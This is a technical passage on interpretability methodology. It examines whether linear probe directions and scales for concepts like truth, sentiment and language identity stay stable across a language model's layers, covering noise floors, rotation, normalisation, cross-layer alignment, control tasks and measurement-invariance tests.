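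One possible reason for the stability is that late layers change the residual stream less. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* found that in Llama 3.1 70B, the size of each layer's contribution relative to the residual stream drops sharply near the middle of the network and stays low until the last few layers. But the model doesn't necessarily use a stable direction. Gilg's team added each layer's own preference direction to the stream. This changed Gemma's choices most at layer 23 and had little effect above layer 35, where the direction was still stable.

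A grid of correlations tests direction but not scale, because a correlation stays the same if every score doubles or rises by the same amount. A probe could transfer perfectly from layer 30 to layer 50 by this measure while the average task's score changed sign. Recording the mean and standard deviation of the scores in each cell would reveal such shifts and changes in scale.

Probes can also transfer well despite a low cosine between their weights. Suppose the activations have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 100 and 1, and two probes have weights (1, 1) and (1, −1). The cosine between the weights is 0, but the probes' scores have a correlation of (100 − 1)/(100 + 1), or 0.98, because the first coordinate accounts for most of the variance in both. If the researcher first divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, the equivalent weights are (10, 1) and (10, −1), and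 their cosine is also 0.98. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) makes this adjustment before comparing directions from two models.

### How much of the disagreement is noise

Two estimates of a direction differ somewhat even at the same layer, because each comes from a limited sample. To measure this difference, a researcher can refit the probe on resampled training data, or on two separate halves of it, and compute the cosine between the resulting directions. Resampling only the test data isn't enough, because the probes stay the same. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* resampled only its test items, so its finding that the layer of peak accuracy is very uncertain doesn't show how much the probes' directions would vary.

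For a difference of means, theory predicts the answer. Each estimate is the true difference plus an error, and in a space with thousands of dimensions, independent errors are nearly at right angles to each other and to the true difference. If the true difference has squared length $\delta^2$ and the error from $n$ pairs of examples has squared length $v/n$, then

$$\cos \approx \frac{\delta^2}{\delta^2 + v/n} = \frac{1}{1 + c/n}, \qquad c = \frac{v}{\delta^2}$$

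*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026), a study of how concept directions change with depth, reports a typical $c$ of about 3.3 for GPT-2 and 49 for Gemma-2-2B. With 125 pairs in each half, the formula gives cosines of 0.97 and 0.72, respectively. Henry's measurements at this sample size were close to these values, ranging from 0.966 to 0.975 in seven models, with a mean of 0.970, and reaching 0.760 in Gemma-2-2B. Henry calls this value the noise floor, but it is the highest cosine we can expect between layers even if the direction doesn't change.

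The concepts were easy to read from Gemma-2-2B despite its low figure. A probe trained on half of the pairs classified the other half with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.999. But 250 pairs were too few to estimate a direction precisely. By the formula, an agreement of 0.95 requires $19c$ pairs, or about 63 for GPT-2 and 930 for Gemma-2-2B. Without this check, someone could find low cosines between Gemma's layers and report a rotation that was mostly sampling error.

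Noise can also differ between the two layers. If the errors are independent and the layers' own agreements are $r_a$ and $r_b$, then

$$\cos_{\text{observed}} \approx \cos_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_a r_b}$$

Psychometricians use a formula of the same form to correct correlations between unreliable tests.

### Henry's maps of concept directions

The second version of Henry's study, from August 2026, covers 17 concepts, such as negation, sentiment and urgency, in 29 base models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Each concept has about 250 pairs of passages, one that expresses the concept and one that doesn't. At every layer, Henry takes the difference between the mean activations of the two classes as the concept's direction, and measures the separation between the classes relative to their spread. This separation rises and falls with depth, and Henry divides the curve at the low points between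 peaks, treating each segment as a zone in which the concept forms.

The cosine between a concept's direction in the first layer of a zone and its direction in the last layer averaged 0.285 across 493 combinations of concept and model. The cosine was below 0.5 in 91.5% of them. Every model's average was below 0.5, ranging from 0.10 in GPT-2 to 0.49 in Qwen2.5-3B.

The gap between the observed cosine of 0.285 and the noise floor of 0.970 somewhat overstates the evidence that the direction turns, because Henry measured the floor where separation peaks and the direction is easiest to estimate. Henry acknowledges that estimates at the start of a zone are noisier. But by the correction formula, if the direction never turned and the agreement at the end of the zone were 0.97, the agreement at the start would have to be about 0.08 to produce an observed cosine of 0.285. Noise alone is therefore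 unlikely to explain the low cosine in most zones.

It's harder to say that a single concept rotated. The zones cover the whole depth of the network, so a concept's first zone starts at the first layer. In 111 combinations, one zone spans the entire network, and the cosine compares the first layer with the last. A low cosine in these cases may mean that the concept didn't yet exist at the first layer rather than that its direction rotated.

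Wider zones have lower cosines (a correlation of −0.53), so different settings for dividing the curve would change the average cosine even if the models stayed the same. The largest change between neighbouring layers is almost unrelated to zone width. It averaged 0.380, or a cosine of 0.62 across a single layer. This is better evidence of abrupt turns, though choosing the largest change also tends to select the noisiest estimates.

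Henry estimates each layer's direction separately, and so uses "rotation" to mean a difference between these estimates, not an observed motion. Henry takes the absolute value of every cosine, reasoning that the sign depends only on which class the researcher labels positive. But the labels are the same at every layer, so the sign matters when comparing layers. If the direction reversed completely between two layers, the absolute value would show no rotation, even though a probe carried over unchanged would score the examples in reverse.

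Henry also tested whether it is better to take a probe after the rotation than at the layer where separation peaks. Henry removed each direction from the activations and measured how much separation between the classes was left at the final layer. Removing the later direction left less separation in 341 of the 493 combinations (69.2%). However, later removal has an advantage because the model has fewer layers left to rebuild the concept. Compared with removal at control layers of similar depth, chosen without regard to rotation, removal after the rotation left less separation only 53.3% of the time, which is no better than chance. The results therefore support probing at a later layer, but they don't show that it helps to wait until the direction stops rotating.

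The first version of the study, from May 2026, claimed that such a control confirmed the benefit of settling. That control removed a direction at one layer, while the method being tested removed directions at several. In the second version, Henry withdrew this claim, along with claims that the advantage depended on a model's size and type of attention. The rotation measurements don't depend on this comparison.

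### What rotation costs a fixed probe

Suppose that at layer 30, true and false statements are 4 standard deviations apart along the best direction, and that the noise is equally large in every direction. The best probe then has an AUROC of $\Phi(4/\sqrt{2})$, or 0.998. A probe from an earlier layer with a cosine of 0.285 to that direction picks up only part of the separation:

$$4 \times 0.285 = 1.14, \qquad \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.14}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.79$$

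If the classes were also 4 standard deviations apart at the earlier layer, the gap measured by the fixed probe would shrink by 71%. In the measurement model, the loading has fallen to 0.285 of its earlier value, so metric invariance fails. A refitted probe would show that truth is as readable as before, but a researcher using only the fixed probe might mistake the smaller gap for a loss of belief. If the cosine were −0.285, the fixed probe's AUROC would be 0.21.

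The cosine between two layers' directions doesn't by itself determine how well a probe transfers, because layers add to the residual stream. Suppose the difference between the average true and false activations is (2, 0) at layer 10, and later layers add (0, 6.73) to it by layer 30. The new difference, (2, 6.73), has a cosine of 0.285 with the old one. But the original difference remains, and if the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.5 at both layers, the layer-10 probe separates the classes by 4 standard deviations at both. A probe refitted at layer 30 would separate them by 14. The same cosine could also occur if the model had moved the information to a different direction, and the transfer grid can distinguish the two cases.

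Even when the information does move, nothing need be lost. If the later layers apply a rotation $R$ to every activation, so that $h_{30} = R\,h_{10}$, then rotating the probe in the same way gives

$$(Rw)\cdot(Rh_{10}) = w \cdot h_{10}$$

Every statement keeps the same score. A direction has meaning only in relation to the activations it applies to, so a low cosine between two layers' directions isn't evidence that the property changed, and a high one doesn't prove that it stayed the same.

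Henry mentions a preliminary experiment, on only one concept in one model, which suggests that such changes also matter for steering. In the deep layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, adding a single fixed direction for sentiment had almost no effect, while adding a direction estimated separately at each layer had the strongest effect in the experiment.

### Language identity outside the main directions

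Whether language identity appears to move between layers depends on which directions the researcher examines. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* found that language could be read at every layer. At layers 7 to 19 in BLOOM-7.1B and layers 1 to 28 in SmolLM3-3B, however, it could not be read from the directions that hold 98% of the variance.

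One measure of language mixing uses only the high-variance directions. It fits a cluster for each language and calculates the share of tokens that fit another language's cluster better than their own. At the layers where languages seemed most mixed, only two of the thousands of directions had high variance. In Qwen3-8B, a probe on the remaining directions could still tell the languages apart almost perfectly, even where this share reached 90% and the languages seemed to have merged almost completely.

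A ranking by variance can't show whether the language direction turned between layers, which is what matters for a fixed probe. Cosines between the language probes of neighbouring layers, or a transfer grid, would measure this directly. Reducing activations to their leading components before comparing layers risks discarding the property of interest.

### Growing activations and outlier coordinates

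Even if a direction stays the same between layers, its scale may change, because the residual stream is a sum that tends to grow as layers add to it. If $n$ additions are independent and each has a typical size of $c$, the total has a typical size of $c\sqrt{n}$, so it is eight times as large after 64 additions as after one. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains that growth can be closer to linear early in training, when the additions point roughly the same way. Earlier work summarised in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) found exponential growth in several models.

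The length of the activation vector grows by different amounts in different models. Over the layers that *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) analysed, it grew by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base and only 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B. Growth also depends on the model's design. For example, the model in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) divides the residual stream by $\sqrt{n}$ to keep its size roughly constant.

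If activations grow between layers, a fixed probe's classifications can change as well as its scores. For example, a probe with a constant of −4 might give the average true statement a score of 2 and the average false one −2. If every activation grows 4.4-fold, those scores become 22.4 and 4.8. The probe now classifies both statements as true, because the constant didn't grow with the activations. The AUROC stays the same because the growth doesn't change how the probe ranks the statements.

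Dividing each activation by its length brings probe scores closer to what later computations can use, but it doesn't put scores from different layers on one scale. Each layer's attention and MLP already receive a normalised copy of the stream, which, as *Scaling Adaptive Depth* points out, discards differences in length between tokens. After normalising, however, models multiply each coordinate by a learned weight. *LayerRoPE* (2026) found that in 16 language models these weights change with depth in both size and direction, so two layers would receive differently stretched versions of the same activation.

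Dividing by length also works badly when a few coordinates are far larger than the rest, because those few determine the length and any change in them rescales all the others.

The same coordinates can ruin a probe, as in Gemma 3, where a single one made the separation collapse or change sign. *Don't Ask* corrects for this by dividing the difference of means by the variance, coordinate by coordinate:

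$$v \propto \frac{\bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathrm{Var}^{+} + \mathrm{Var}^{-}\right)}$$

A small example shows why this helps. Suppose one coordinate really separates happy from sad responses, with a difference of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. A second coordinate has a standard deviation of 100. With 24 responses of each kind, the average of the second coordinate could easily differ by −10 through chance, so the uncorrected direction is (2, −10). Now suppose that in a new set of texts, the second coordinate happens to be 5 higher for the happy ones. The gap in the scores is

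$$2 \times 2 + (-10) \times 5 = -46$$

The gap has the wrong sign and is only about 0.05 standard deviations of the scores. After the correction, the direction is (2, −0.001), and the gap has the right sign and is about 2 standard deviations.

With this correction, all 32 of the study's probes separated held-out texts in the intended direction at the layers the study selected, by 1.5 to 6.3 standard deviations. But the correction also makes each direction depend on the variances at its own layer. If a coordinate becomes noisier between two layers, its weight falls and the direction changes, even if the difference between happy and sad responses stays the same.

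### Putting scores on a common scale

Researchers can adjust scores in several ways before comparing layers. To see how these adjustments differ, suppose the average truth score falls by 1.5 between layers 10 and 30 while the spread of the scores stays the same. The average could have fallen because the model's average belief fell or because only the probe's intercept did. The table shows the change in average score that a researcher would report in each case.

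| Treatment of the scores | Belief fell by 1.5 | Only the intercept fell by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Standardised at each layer | 0 | 0 |
| Calibrated against the labels at each layer | 0 | 0 |
| Aligned by an affine map fitted to the same statements | 0 | 0 |
| Adjusted by reference statements with constant belief | −1.5 | 0 |

To standardise, the researcher subtracts the layer's mean score and divides by its standard deviation. In the notation of the measurement model, this gives

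$$z_\ell = \frac{s_\ell - \mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell} = \frac{\lambda_\ell(\eta_\ell - \alpha_\ell) + \varepsilon_\ell}{\sqrt{\lambda_\ell^2\psi_\ell + \theta_\ell}}$$

The formula no longer contains the intercept $\tau_\ell$, which removes the artefact. But it also subtracts the average belief $\alpha_\ell$, so the average standardised score is zero at every layer, whatever the value of $\alpha_\ell$. If the model's belief in every statement fell by the same amount, the standardised scores would not change. Dividing by the standard deviation similarly hides a real increase in how much belief varies between statements.

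Standardised scores are still useful for relative claims. If the Vienna statement drops from one standard deviation above the mean to one below, it has fallen relative to the other statements. That could mean the model came to represent it as less likely to be true, or the others as more likely.

Standardising activations raises the same issue as standardising scores. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* standardises each coordinate at each layer before fitting that layer's probe, which does no harm because the paper compares only accuracies. To follow average scores across layers with a fixed probe, a researcher should instead reuse the means and standard deviations from the layer where the probe was trained. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* similarly reuses the original standardisation when it transfers a probe between models. Changes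 in the average score then remain visible, though they may still be artefacts.

Calibration turns scores into probabilities that match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the statements with a probability of 0.8 are true. A common method fits a logistic curve to the scores and labels:

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a_\ell s_i + c_\ell)}}$$

If $y_i$ is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, the best-fitting $c_\ell$ satisfies

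$$\sum_i (y_i - p_i) = 0$$

The average probability therefore equals the share of true statements in the set. If half of them are true, the average is 0.5 at every layer, so calibration hides a change in average belief just as standardisation does.

Calibrated probabilities also measure how well the score predicts the labels, not how confident the model is. With equal numbers of true and false statements and normally distributed scores, true statements get an average probability of about 0.97 when the two groups are 4 standard deviations apart, and about 0.63 when they are 1.14 apart. Rotation of the direction between layers could cause this entire fall in a fixed probe, even if its scores are calibrated at both layers. The probability is how confident an observer should be in the statement given the probe's score, and the model's own confidence may not have changed.

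Only the correction by reference statements, in the last row of the table, distinguishes the two cases, and it relies on assumptions that cannot be derived from the scores or the labels.

### Aligning the layers

If the direction has turned, the researcher can map one layer's activations to the other's before applying a probe. From simplest to most flexible, the options are no map, which is reasonable because the layers share their axes; a single scaling factor to correct for growth in the activations; a rotation; and an affine map, which can also stretch, shrink and shift. It's best to try them in this order and measure how much each one improves transfer on statements not used to fit it. If a scaling factor is enough, the direction is stable, but if only an affine map works, little of the original measurement scale carries over.

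To fit a rotation, one takes activations for the same inputs at both layers and solves

$$\min_{R^\top R = I} \sum_i \|R\,h_{10,i} - h_{30,i}\|^2$$

This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem. *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025) lists its solution among the tools for transferring directions between separately trained models, whose axes don't correspond. A rotation preserves all distances and angles, so it can't create a separation that wasn't there. But the fit depends mostly on directions with large variance. In the multilingual models where two directions account for 98% of the variance, a rotation could match those two almost perfectly and still misalign the language direction.

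An affine map replaces $R\,h$ with $A h + c$. Its least-squares fit matches the two layers' averages exactly:

$$A\,\bar h_{10} + c = \bar h_{30}$$

A layer-30 probe must therefore give the same average score to the mapped layer-10 activations as to the real layer-30 ones, which explains the zeros in the table. The researcher can avoid this by fitting the map to other text and assuming that average belief doesn't change on that text.

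An affine map has two further weaknesses. It can fit a small sample perfectly. For example, 250 pairs provide 500 activations, and in a stream with 2,048 coordinates, a linear map can usually reproduce all 500 targets exactly. It can also perform computation that the network does only in later layers, as a tuned lens does when it shows "Vienna" at a layer that represents only "Austria" and "capital". A rotation is less prone to this because it has fewer free parameters.

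### Dictionaries shared across layers

Another option is to learn a common set of features from several layers at once instead of aligning probes afterwards. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Each feature has a direction $d_i$ and, on a given input, a strength $f_i$. Researchers usually train a separate autoencoder for each layer, so they still have to work out which feature at layer 10 corresponds to which feature at layer 30.

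Two designs build in an answer. A crosscoder gives each feature one strength per input but a separate direction at each layer. A multi-layer sparse autoencoder gives it one direction but a separate strength at each layer:

$$\text{crosscoder: } h_\ell \approx b_\ell + \sum_i f_i\, d_{i,\ell} \qquad\quad \text{multi-layer: } h_\ell \approx b + \sum_i f_{i,\ell}\, d_i$$

A crosscoder can represent a feature whose direction changes between layers. But the feature's activation on a given input, $f_i$, is the same at every layer, so the feature can't be strong at layer 10 and weak at layer 30 for the Vienna statement alone. The lengths of its directions may differ between layers, but the ratio between them is the same for every input. If the model's assessment of a few statements did change between layers, the crosscoder would have to represent the change with additional features or leave it in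 the reconstruction error.

The multi-layer design can show a feature that weakens between layers for one statement but not for another, but it assumes that the feature's direction stays the same across layers. If a concept's direction changes, representing it takes several features in the dictionary, and one will weaken as another appears. Someone who tracked only the first would wrongly conclude that the concept had disappeared.

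Growth in the activations affects both designs because they are trained to minimise squared error. If one layer's activations are 4.4 times as large as another's, the same relative error in that layer adds about 19 times as much to the loss. Researchers can rescale each layer before training, but they then have to choose a scale again.

A single feature may also match a concept poorly. When Henry compared concept directions in Gemma-2-2B with the features of ordinary sparse autoencoders, the best-matching feature for each of the 17 concepts had a cosine similarity of 0.51 to 0.84 with the concept's direction. Part of the mismatch may be due to noise, because 250 pairs are too few to estimate the directions well in that model.

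Crosscoders may be most useful for suggesting which directions to pair across layers. A researcher could take a feature's directions at layers 10 and 30 and use each as a probe at its own layer, allowing the two scores to differ on any given statement. The crosscoder would learn the pairing from ordinary text, without truth labels. The two directions could still represent different properties. For example, if familiar phrases are usually true in the training text, a single feature could combine familiarity at layer 10 with truth at layer 30.

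## Testing whether scores at two layers reflect one property

A probe's direction and scale can carry over between layers even when its scores reflect different properties at each, such as the familiarity of a phrase at layer 10 and its truth at layer 30. Curves of probe accuracy against depth are the usual evidence for where a model represents a property, but they can't rule this out.

### What a rising accuracy curve means

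Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, drew these curves for networks that classify images. In ResNet-50, the probes' error fell almost steadily, from 99% at the input to 31% near the output. It's tempting to infer that the later layers contain more information about the image, but they can't. If $X$ is the correct label, $Y$ the activations at one layer, and $Z$ the activations that the next layer computes from $Y$ alone, then

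$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. This is the data-processing inequality. Alain and Bengio illustrate it with a photograph of a lion and a printout of raw bytes. The bytes contain more information, but only the photograph would help someone escape. What rises with depth is how easily a linear classifier can extract the label.

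Probe accuracy can rise with depth even if the network has learned nothing. Alain and Bengio found that probe error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers of a small, untrained network for recognising handwritten digits.

The inequality also applies to language models. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) proves that the vectors BERT computes for a sentence contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence itself, and concludes that, on this definition, it makes no sense to look for syntax in them. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, conclude instead that mutual information is the wrong quantity to estimate. An encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the readable version, because the definition allows unlimited work to break the code. They use a measure that counts only what a chosen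 family of probes, $\mathcal{V}$, can extract from a representation $R$:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid R)$$

Here $Y$ is the property, and $H_{\mathcal V}$ is the uncertainty left after the best probe in the family makes its predictions. If the family contains only linear probes, this quantity can rise with depth. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) similarly shows that processing can increase information for an agent with limited data.

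The data-processing inequality applies to the activations at all token positions together. A probe often takes the vector at a single position, which can gain information because attention brings it in from other positions. Suppose a test set consists of the four statements that the Danube or the Manzanares flows through Vienna or Madrid, and a probe takes the vector at the city's name. Before the first layer, this vector identifies only the city. One of the two statements about each city is true, so the vector contains no information about truth. Once attention has copied in the river's name, the vector contains one bit of information about truth, enough to classify all four statements correctly. The activations as a whole have gained no information, since the river's name was already present at its own position.

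Even then, a linear probe may stay at chance, because truth depends on the combination of river and city, and neither alone predicts the answer. Accuracy would stay flat while the information arrived and rise only after a later layer had computed whether the two match.

Whether a probe uses the vector at one position or an average over positions also affects how its score changes with depth. *Where meaning lives* (2026) tested 58 psycholinguistic features in ten models, using three ways to extract a word's vector, and found that the depth at which a feature seems to be encoded depends on the extraction method.

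### Control tasks and word identity

Probes at two layers can reach similar accuracy by using different information. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this in ELMo, a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers above its word embeddings. Earlier work had found that probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, did better on the first layer than on the second.

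Hewitt and Liang suspected that word identity was responsible. "Vienna" is nearly always a proper noun, so a probe that recognises the word can label it without any representation of grammar. To measure this, they built a control task in which they randomly gave each distinct word one of 45 tags and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. "Vienna" might always be tagged as a verb, for example. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising which one goes with each word. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

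| Activations | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network on ELMo's word embeddings | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The first-layer probe is 0.6 points more accurate than the second-layer probe but 5.4 points less selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that it is slightly more accurate because it can identify words more easily, not because the first layer represents grammar better. The second-layer probe is barely more accurate than a probe on an untrained network, but it depends much less on word identity. The pattern was less consistent when probes had to find which word each word depends on grammatically. On that task, one kind of probe had a selectivity of 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second.

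Selectivity doesn't settle which layer has more information about grammar, because it subtracts one accuracy from another without separating their sources. *Conditional probing* addresses this by giving the probe the original word embedding $B$ as well as the layer's activation $h_\ell$, and measuring how much the activation adds:

$$\mathrm{Perf}([B;\,h_\ell]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B;\,0])$$

The usual comparison subtracts the performance of a separate probe on the embedding. By that measure, ELMo's first and second layers scored 0.20 and 0.16 bits for parts of speech. With the embedding included in both probes, they scored 0.22 and 0.20, halving the gap. Hewitt and colleagues found that the apparent loss of part-of-speech information in the later layers of RoBERTa, a transformer, was limited to information available from the word embedding. For named entities and sentiment, including the embedding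 in both probes didn't change the trend.

Word identity is still a likely confound in newer models. *Echoes of BERT* (2025) examined 25 models, including Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1, and found that linear probes could recover a word's dictionary form mainly in the early layers, but its inflection, such as tense or number, in all layers. A linear probe can therefore rely on word identity more easily at layer 2 than at layer 30.

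*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that random tags don't isolate what the probe itself learns. Its method, which extracts properties by prompting the model, scored 74.5% on random tags, although other tests suggested that the method contributed little of its own. The activations make words identifiable, which helps with any task defined word by word. The objection matters more for choosing between kinds of probe than for comparing layers with the same kind, because a researcher comparing layers wants to know how easily words can be recognised at each one.

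### The check at layer 0

A simpler check is to run the probe on the input embeddings (layer 0), before the model has computed anything. *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment* (Leung, 2026) did this with Gemma 3 1B. A probe for positive and negative adjectives classified every held-out example correctly at layer 0, and its accuracy stayed near 100% at all later layers. None of the test adjectives were in the probe's training data, but words like "glorious" and "wonderful" already have similar embeddings, so the probe could succeed without any computation by the model.

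Leung then made the label depend on both the adjective and whether it was negated. "Wonderful" and "not terrible" counted as positive, and "terrible" and "not wonderful" as negative, so neither the adjective nor the negation alone predicted the label. Accuracy was now exactly 50% at layer 0, 73% at layer 4, 97% at layer 6 and 100% from layer 8. Leung averaged the activations over all tokens, so the probe's input at layer 0 already depended on both words. Accuracy rose because their combination became linearly readable, as in the example of the rivers.

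At layer 20, both probes would have perfect or near-perfect accuracy. The adjective probe's accuracy there doesn't show whether it is still using the meanings of single words or is using a judgement about the whole phrase. Testing it on negated phrases would show which, because a probe that used only the adjective would get them wrong.

Failure at layer 0 is less informative for probes at a single position. A truth probe at the last token of "The Danube flows through Vienna" receives only "Vienna" before the first layer, so it will fail even if the probes at later layers respond only to a familiar pairing of words. A classifier trained on all the words of the statement is a better baseline.

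### Equal accuracy with different sensitivity to a nuisance

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows that even perfect accuracy leaves the measured property open. Let $T$ be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it criticises it, and let $N$ be the same for the food. Food is then a nuisance, an attribute other than the target that may also move the score. Compare two scores:

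$$s_1 = T, \qquad s_2 = T + \alpha N, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1$$

Suppose $\alpha = 0.8$. Under $s_2$, reviews that criticise the service score 0 or 0.8, and reviews that praise it score 1 or 1.8. Reviews that praise the service still always rank higher, so both scores have an AUROC of 1, and no test of how well they rank $T$ on these reviews can distinguish them. But rewriting the sentence about food changes $s_2$ by 0.8, which is 80% of the effect of changing $T$, and leaves $s_1$ unchanged.

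Klein measured how much this happens using Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In each model, Klein fitted ten linear probes at each of seven depths, varying the fitting method and regularisation, which gave 70 probes for each combination of target and nuisance. In the main condition, the nuisance matched the target in 90% of the training texts. Klein then tested the probes on pairs of texts that differed mainly in the nuisance. Crowd workers wrote the edits to the restaurant texts, and a language model produced the others, for example by changing the pronouns and first name in a biography. That model and one from the Qwen family then judged each pair, and Klein counted only the pairs that both accepted.

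Sensitivity is the average shift in the score when the nuisance changes, divided by the gap between the average scores of the two target classes. A value of 0 means no net shift, and 1 means that changing the nuisance moves the score as far as changing the target class. The ranges below cover only probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's.

| Target and nuisance | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
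|---|---|---|
| Opinion of service; opinion of food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse; gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative product review; first-person wording | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
| Negative product review; negation | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

Among 65 equally accurate occupation probes in Qwen, changing a person's gender moved the score by 9% to 42% of the distance between nurses and surgeons. Accuracy didn't help identify the less sensitive probes, because its rank correlation with sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to 0.38 across settings. Responding properly to the target didn't help either, because every restaurant probe with nearly the best AUROC responded almost fully to edits that changed the opinion of the service.

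Most of the sensitivity came from the training data. When first-person wording and negation had the same correlation with the target in training, first-person wording moved the scores more, even though it has no relation to sentiment in ordinary product reviews. When the nuisance matched the target in only half of the training texts, the average shift stayed within 0.08 of zero for occupation and both product-review settings, but still reached 0.28 for restaurant reviews in Qwen. Klein found that the directions for service and food overlap in these models, with cosines of 0.65 to 0.83, so balanced training data may not be enough to remove this sensitivity.

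The edits are imperfect. Agreement between the two judges was only poor to moderate, and two other language models rated 12% to 22% of the accepted negation edits as changing the meaning or breaking the text. Klein also tested only linear probes, on activations averaged over tokens. The main limitation for comparing layers is that the ranges pool all seven depths, so the spread from 0.09 to 0.42 may come partly from depth and partly from the ten ways of fitting a probe.

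### Repeating the test at each layer

A researcher can calculate the same figure separately for each layer. If $x_i$ is a text, $x_i'$ is its edited version and $\Delta_\ell$ is the gap between the average scores of the two target classes at layer $\ell$, then

$$\mathrm{CF}_\ell = \frac{1}{n\,\Delta_\ell}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[s_\ell(x_i') - s_\ell(x_i)\right]$$

All the edits should change the nuisance in the same direction, or the researcher should reverse the sign for any that don't. The researcher can use the same pairs of texts at every layer. To see how precisely the data determine the difference between two layers, the researcher resamples the pairs and recalculates both figures each time.

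Suppose the gap between nurses and surgeons is 2 points at both layers, and changing a biography from female to male raises the score by 0.2 at layer 10 and 0.8 at layer 30. Dividing by the gap gives a sensitivity of 0.1 at layer 10 and 0.4 at layer 30. A male nurse's biography may then score closer to "surgeon" at layer 30 only because gender affects the score more there.

Holding the fitting method and regularisation constant across layers helps, because differences in them contribute to the spread in Klein's data. Changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the average shift, so Klein also reports the average absolute shift and compares it with the shift from placebo edits, which replace neutral words with synonyms. For a frozen probe, the researcher should also report the shift in points, since $\Delta_\ell$ may change between layers.

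For a truth probe, one could reword "The Danube flows through Vienna" as "Vienna is among the cities on the Danube's course", which is still true but less familiar. If the score drops sharply at layer 10 but barely moves at layer 30, the two scores contain different mixtures of truth and familiarity. If the score changes equally at both layers, this rules out only a difference in sensitivity to familiarity, because another factor, such as sentence length, could still affect the two scores differently.

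If the sensitivity differs, the researcher can remove the nuisance before fitting. Klein's version projects out the average within-class difference in activations between texts with and without the nuisance. For occupation in Qwen, this lowered the sensitivity from 0.22 to 0.07, and the AUROC was equivalent. The researcher would have to repeat the test afterwards, because the remaining sensitivity could still depend on depth.

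### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed a wider check for psychological tests. Measures of the same trait should agree even when the methods differ, and they should agree more than measures of different traits that share a method. For example, depression scores from a questionnaire and an interview should correlate more strongly than depression and anxiety scores from two questionnaires. Researchers arrange all the correlations in a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

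Mechanistic Validity, an online framework for judging claims about the internal workings of networks, applies the matrix to circuits, which are sets of components that together perform a task. The circuits that two methods find for one task should be more alike than the circuits that one method finds for two tasks. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes using the matrix to evaluate models' answers, for instance by testing knowledge of the same Bengali idiom in English and in Bengali.

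For probes, layers can take the place of methods. Suppose a researcher fits one probe for truth and one for familiarity at each of layers 10 and 30, then scores the same statements with all four probes. The table gives two invented sets of correlations between the scores.

| Pair of scores | One property per label | Layer-10 "truth" is mostly familiarity |
|---|---|---|
| Truth at 10, truth at 30 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
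| Truth at 10, familiarity at 10 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Truth at 30, familiarity at 30 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Truth at 10, familiarity at 30 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

In the middle column, the two truth probes agree with each other more than either agrees with a familiarity probe. In the right-hand column, the layer-10 truth probe agrees more with both familiarity probes than with the other truth probe. In that case, the two truth probes could still have equally high AUROCs if familiar statements were usually true in the layer-10 data. The test statements should include familiar falsehoods and obscure truths, because otherwise truth and familiarity will correlate whatever the probes measure.

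Scores from two layers are less independent than scores from a questionnaire and an interview. The layer-30 activation is a sum that includes the layer-10 activation, so even a random direction, applied at both layers, may give correlated scores. The researcher should measure this baseline correlation and expect a higher one from the truth probes. Training the two truth probes on different subjects, such as cities at one layer and animals at the other, also helps because the probes then share fewer accidental features.

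The correlation matrix can support the claim that two probes respond to the same property. But correlations stay the same when all of a probe's scores shift by the same amount, so comparing average belief between the two layers also requires equal loadings and intercepts.

### A full invariance test with several probes

To test loadings and intercepts, a researcher needs several indicators of the same construct at each layer. These could be four truth probes trained on statements about cities, arithmetic, animals and history, all applied to one common set of test statements. For probe $j$ at layer $\ell$ and statement $i$, the model is

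$$s_{j\ell i} = \tau_{j\ell} + \lambda_{j\ell}\,\eta_{\ell i} + \varepsilon_{j\ell i}$$

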